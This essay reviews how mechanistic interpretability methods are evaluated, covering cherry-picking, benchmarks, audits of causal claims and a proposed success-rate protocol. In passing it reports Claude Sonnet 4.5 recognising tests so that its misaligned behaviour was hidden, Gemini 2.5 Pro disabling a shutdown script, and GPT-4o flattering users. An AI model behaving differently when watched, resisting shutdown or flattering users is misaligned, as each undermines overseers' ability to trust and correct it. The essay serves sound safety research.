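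Both replies show that SAEs can steer a model much better than AxBench suggested if the user picks the right features. This helps someone who can choose among the concepts an SAE handles well, but AxBench is closer to the situation of an engineer who has to control one particular concept.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

A test that has known answers and uses natural behaviour is still missing. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built one mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. They gave the users' prompts to several open models and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected answers. An AI agent then made various edits to each prompt to find out what had caused the unexpected answer.

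In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names had been causing the error.

The researchers then asked another AI, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points and as ineffective if it changed it by 15 or less. Opus always saw the conversation, and in some versions it could also use an interpretability tool, either an SAE or one of two tools that describe a model's internal activity in ordinary language.

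None of the tools improved the predictions for either model tested. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how Opus used the tools. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the most verbose tool's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect in only 0.6 percent of cases.

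Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tools do well on planted traits because a planted trait often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural mistake is usually visible in the prompt, but it is hard to work out which part matters. The test did not include attribution graphs, which are meant to trace such connections between prompt and output. It also excluded interventions, because changing the model's activity is close to running the experiment whose result Opus had to predict.

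The group also examined four published case studies in which researchers had used one of the tools to explain a puzzling behaviour, such as planning ahead in a rhyming couplet. Opus could guess each explanation from a description of the behaviour alone. This suggests that case studies need a baseline too, although the test is not clean because Opus may have read about some of the findings during training.

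Companies now use interpretability where no such check is possible. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used it in its system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to look for thoughts the model does not write down, such as recognising that it is being tested. Most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

Such warnings do not cover how the company picked the episodes. A long enough search will turn up some false examples, so readers need to know how many conversations the company searched and what rule it used to select the ones it printed.

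## What standard of evidence should apply

Interpretability methods have mostly looked better in case studies than on tasks chosen in advance. How much this counts against them depends on their purpose, which researchers disagree about.

### Judging a method by its discoveries

Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to their companion paper for systematic scores, but they regard qualitative case studies as "ultimately the best judge of a method's value". They describe interpretability as pre-paradigmatic, meaning researchers have not yet settled on its basic concepts. If features turn out to be the wrong unit of analysis, even a precise score for them will measure the wrong thing. They add that descriptive work was essential to many conceptual breakthroughs in biology.

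They also expect that finding the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it. A researcher can train a probe to check whether a model plans its rhymes, but only after thinking of that possibility. If finding the right explanation takes 20 guesses and each takes two days to test, the search lasts 40 days. A graph that cuts the number of guesses to two would save 36 days, so researchers could examine many useless graphs for each useful one and still save time.

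This is a good defence of graphs as a source of hypotheses, even if the success rate is low, but it assumes that people would need many guesses without a graph. Lindsey and colleagues believe they would have needed many, but they did not test this. Karvonen and colleagues ran such a test on four case studies that used a different tool, and a language model guessed every explanation from the behaviour alone.

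The comparison with a microscope also has a limit. To measure how heavy a malaria infection is, a doctor has to count parasites across many parts of a blood sample, including the uninteresting ones.

### Whether striking results have lasted

Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field has had long enough to prove itself. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they wrote that its findings had regularly caused excitement but that "none have stood the test of time". One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. Researchers found that the maps barely changed when they replaced layers of the model with random values. Another example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, in which researchers spent months finding a group of components involved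 in one task. These components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the BERT illusion and DeepMind's disappointing results with SAEs.

These are real failures, but Hendrycks and Hiscott chose them, just as other researchers choose successes. Their claim covers every finding, so a single lasting one would refute it. The two-step inference from Dallas to Austin is a good candidate. According to *ADAG*, separate analyses found very similar circuits for it in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 have also held up. Hendrycks and Hiscott's complaint about poor practical returns is better supported, since simple baselines have beaten SAEs on several fixed tasks.

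Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue on theoretical grounds that because a leading model's weights take up terabytes, an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out nearly everything, including the rare cases in which models tend to fail. This is a serious objection to trying to explain a whole model and to any audit that relies on a short summary, but a much weaker objection to an explanation of how a model answered one question. They would rather study broad patterns of activity across many neurons, but researchers can demonstrate those on hand-picked prompts too.

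In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) thinks neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. Potts adds that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Full access to a network makes experiments easy to run and repeat, but it does not guarantee that a short explanation exists. Potts also lists cases in which interpretability led to better models. The discovery of induction heads, the attention heads that find and copy repeated text, for example, helped researchers improve an alternative to the transformer. The list is evidence against the claim that the returns from interpretability are close to zero, but it does not include a count of failures.

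Potts conceded more on safety, writing in August 2025 that there was still no success story to point to. Earlier that year, a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users. OpenAI noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, nobody used a circuit to find or explain the problem.

### Judging a method by measurable tasks

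Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0 percent of the time in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, because it had become good at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, the rate rose to roughly 8 percent. Nanda and colleagues (2025) cite this work in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as an example of how the field should work. The team had a pressing problem, used a simple tool and could measure whether it had helped. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler method.

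Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind want researchers to check their progress on a proxy task, an objective test that stands in for a goal they cannot yet measure directly. They reached this view after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had judged SAEs by how accurately the SAEs reproduced a model's activity with few features, but could not say what a somewhat smaller error would make possible. They learned far more from tests such as detecting harmful requests.

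Some researchers advise trying the simplest method first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that was going to shut it down, they read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to examine the model's internals.

A task can also mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and so could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every strategic lie. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a response on the forum LessWrong, supports the pragmatic approach but regards this as a risk to the whole framework. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by a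 chosen metric at all. A commenter on the original post doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but think that too many researchers already prefer it.

Letting researchers in exploratory projects choose the proxy task after seeing their findings leaves some room for cherry-picking. The task can still expose a false explanation, but readers need to know how many other tasks the researchers considered.

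The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. Jack Lindsey told Nanda's team that objective tasks are useful for validating a finding but not much help in looking for one. Following either camp's rule doesn't produce a success rate, because one discovery or one solved problem is a single case.

### Calls for systematic evaluation

Sharkey and colleagues propose standards for the whole field. Among ways of testing an explanation, they rank highest a fair comparison with other methods on real tasks that weren't chosen to suit the method. They call such tests "relatively uncommon". They also warn that easily defined tasks make circuits look easier to find than they are. Attempts to explain how models do arbitrary tasks have been less successful. Even on a well-chosen task, a circuit may match the model's average behaviour but poorly match its behaviour on individual prompts.

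Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark with four fixed tasks. They chose two because researchers had studied them heavily, and two kinds of multiple-choice question because hardly anyone had. Entrants submit their results to a server, which scores them on prompts that the entrants have never seen. For circuits, the basic measure is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a specified alternative, N is the whole network, C is the circuit running with everything else replaced, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. If the preference is 4 for the whole network, 0 with everything replaced and 3 for the circuit, then f is 0.75. Mueller and colleagues calculate f at ten circuit sizes and measure how far it is from 1 across all of them, so nobody can report only the most flattering size.

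On this measure, where 0 is best, the leading method scored 0.01 on Llama-3.1 8B for the task of completing sentences with the right name, while random circuits scored 0.74. On difficult science questions, which are closer to ordinary use, the best score was 0.18. Circuit methods therefore work on tasks that their developers did not choose, though less well on the hardest one. In one test on Gemma-2 2B, swapping selected SAE features between prompts changed the answer as predicted 70 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the model's ordinary units.

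#### Audits of published claims

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined the assumptions that papers leave unstated. The steering experiments with the Golden Gate Bridge feature are good evidence that its direction affects Claude 3 Sonnet's output. Concluding that Sonnet itself uses this feature as a unit also requires assuming that the SAE found the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to divide up its activity. Lin and Liu cite Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. Lin and Liu want researchers to state such assumptions, test at least one, and explain what would follow if it were false.

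None of the ten papers Lin and Liu audited had a section on these assumptions. Five, including the Claude 3 Sonnet paper by Templeton and colleagues, treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold. Lin and Liu also reported that the Sonnet paper contained no test that could falsify its assumptions. That criticism is fair for the choice of units, but Templeton and colleagues ran experiments that could have contradicted their account of the code-error feature.

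The audit used a small, hand-picked sample, as Lin and Liu acknowledge, and one person did the coding. They later had two people code 30 papers, mostly from titles and abstracts, so the coders would have missed details that appeared only in the body of a paper. The coders agreed only 57 percent of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) recommend avoiding cherry-picking by testing a method on random or complete sets of data and reporting the negative cases. They warn that passing a checklist should not count as proof of good work. They also propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failures and criticism at any time, and gradually turn the lessons into guidelines. Their starting point is a dispute in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of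 the same mechanism, and a third study later found that both were partly right.

#### The uncertainty of a score

Even a well-defined score can owe something to luck. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks researchers to state which inputs and interventions a claim covers, and then to report a confidence interval. For a score between 0 and 1, a simple formula gives the number of tests needed to come within 0.05 of the true average with 95 percent confidence:

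n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

Researchers can easily run many interventions by computer, but they often watch the results come in and stop when the results look good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results. With these intervals, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

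A precise interval around a score does not help if the wrong circuit scores higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size found by four automatic methods. In 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit that did better on a standard score was worse at reproducing the model's answers on new prompts. They trace part of the problem to how researchers test a circuit, which is by replacing the signals from the rest of the model. This makes the circuit run under unusual conditions, which disrupt some circuits more than others.

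Small choices in the analysis can also change the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found that two models seemed to share most of their important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties in the heads' scores. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. They ask researchers to report exactly how they extracted and compared their circuits.

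These proposals do not seem to have changed the field's habits yet. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list cherry-picking as a current problem. They write that papers often present selected examples and may omit failures or how many cases the method covers. They recommend specifying the behaviour, baselines and success criteria before applying a method, but acknowledge that their full protocol may require too many resources for large studies.

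Nobody appears to have applied any of these standards in full to a large production model.

| Proposal | Where its authors have applied it |
|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | Open models with up to 8 billion parameters |
| Lin and Liu | Published papers, including one on Claude 3 Sonnet, but not the models themselves |
| Lan and colleagues | Illustrative examples only |
| Asiaee | Small image classifiers and GPT-2 small |
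| Sheng and Fu | Models with about 416 million parameters, trained on artificial proofs |
| Barez and colleagues | A proposed protocol, without a large trial |

### How to measure the success rate

To replace its estimate of one in four with a measured rate for a current model, Anthropic would first have to define the population. An attribution graph explains a single next token, so the population has to consist of positions in texts, such as every token the model wrote in a large public collection of conversations. Many of these would be commas or the ends of words. The team could filter them out, but should then report what share it removed and limit its conclusions to the rest.

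Someone outside the team would draw 100 positions at random. The researchers could not reword a prompt or replace one that gave a muddled graph.

They would also have to define "insight" before seeing any graphs. For example, a rater could have two hours to study a graph and write down an explanation, and then predict the results of five new experiments on the model, each with two equally likely outcomes. The graph would count as a success if all five predictions were right, which has about a 3 percent chance of happening by guessing. Some experiments could use varied prompts like those that *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* generates automatically.

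Two raters would work independently. The team would mix in 20 control graphs with shuffled feature labels, without telling the raters which ones they were. If the raters found as much insight in the controls as in the real graphs, the real graphs would have the same problem as the neurons in the BERT study. Afterward, the team would publish every graph, including the failures, along with both raters' explanations.

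If both raters judged 25 of the 100 graphs successful, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would be about 17 to 34 percent. That would rule out a rate of one half or one in twenty, at least for this population and definition, but a sample of this size could not reliably detect modest progress. If a later version of the method succeeded on 35 of 100 new prompts, the difference could still be due to chance. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 graphs.

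### What it would cost

At one to two hours per graph, two raters would need a combined 200 to 400 hours for the 100 real graphs and another 40 to 80 for the controls. The total of 240 to 480 hours is 6 to 12 working weeks for one person. If an hour of a researcher's time costs $150, the rating would cost $36,000 to $72,000, plus the cost of making the graphs and running the experiments. The Haiku paper has 27 authors, who could have split the rating into 9 to 18 hours each.

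Automated annotation of 100 graphs would cost $5 at the five cents per graph that Patel and colleagues paid. Larger graphs of a production model would probably cost more, but still far less than human labour. However, a program can produce tidy labels without explaining anything, as it did for addition.

People could instead check a sample of the program's verdicts. Suppose that a program screens 2,000 random graphs and passes 600 of them. The raters check 50 random graphs that it passed and 50 that it failed, and find insight in 35 and 5 of them. The estimated success rate is

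0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

with an interval of roughly 21 to 35 percent. If the raters had checked 100 graphs without any screening and found 28 successes, the interval would have been about 20 to 37 percent, so the program adds only a little precision. It would save more if raters could judge an annotated graph in 15 minutes, which would reduce the work on the 100 real graphs to 50 hours. But a rater who starts from the program's explanation may be too ready to accept it.

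### Obstacles to a fair measurement

Outsiders could already run this protocol on small open models, but they cannot make attribution graphs of Claude. Anthropic would have to make them or give auditors access. Without exposing the weights, a company could commit to one version of its model and transcoder before an outsider draws the prompts. This would prevent the company from choosing convenient prompts or a version that suits them. Public conversations are easier to publish than private ones, but they may not represent how most people use the model.

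Judgments of insight will remain partly subjective. Tan and colleagues' two annotators, for example, initially agreed on only about half of the mathematics and programming cases. Predictions are easier to score than impressions, but the scores will still depend on who makes the predictions. Barez and colleagues note that an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher but unclear to an expert in the subject the model is discussing.

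A success rate could also reward dull graphs. A method might do very well on closing brackets and common phrases, where anyone can predict what the model will do, and fail on everything that people want explained. Barez and colleagues suggest a measure that helps with this:

U = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Suppose raters predict a closing bracket correctly 94 percent of the time without a graph and 95 percent with one. The graph has improved their accuracy by 1 percentage point. If a graph raises their accuracy at predicting the causes of a strange mistake from 55 to 80 percent, the improvement is 25 points.

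Some mechanisms are simple, so rewarding only large gains could pressure researchers to find surprises and read too much into an ordinary graph. It would be better to publish both the share of graphs that led to correct predictions and the average gain over predicting without a graph. Each new version of a method would also need a fresh sample of prompts, because developers could otherwise tune it to the old ones.
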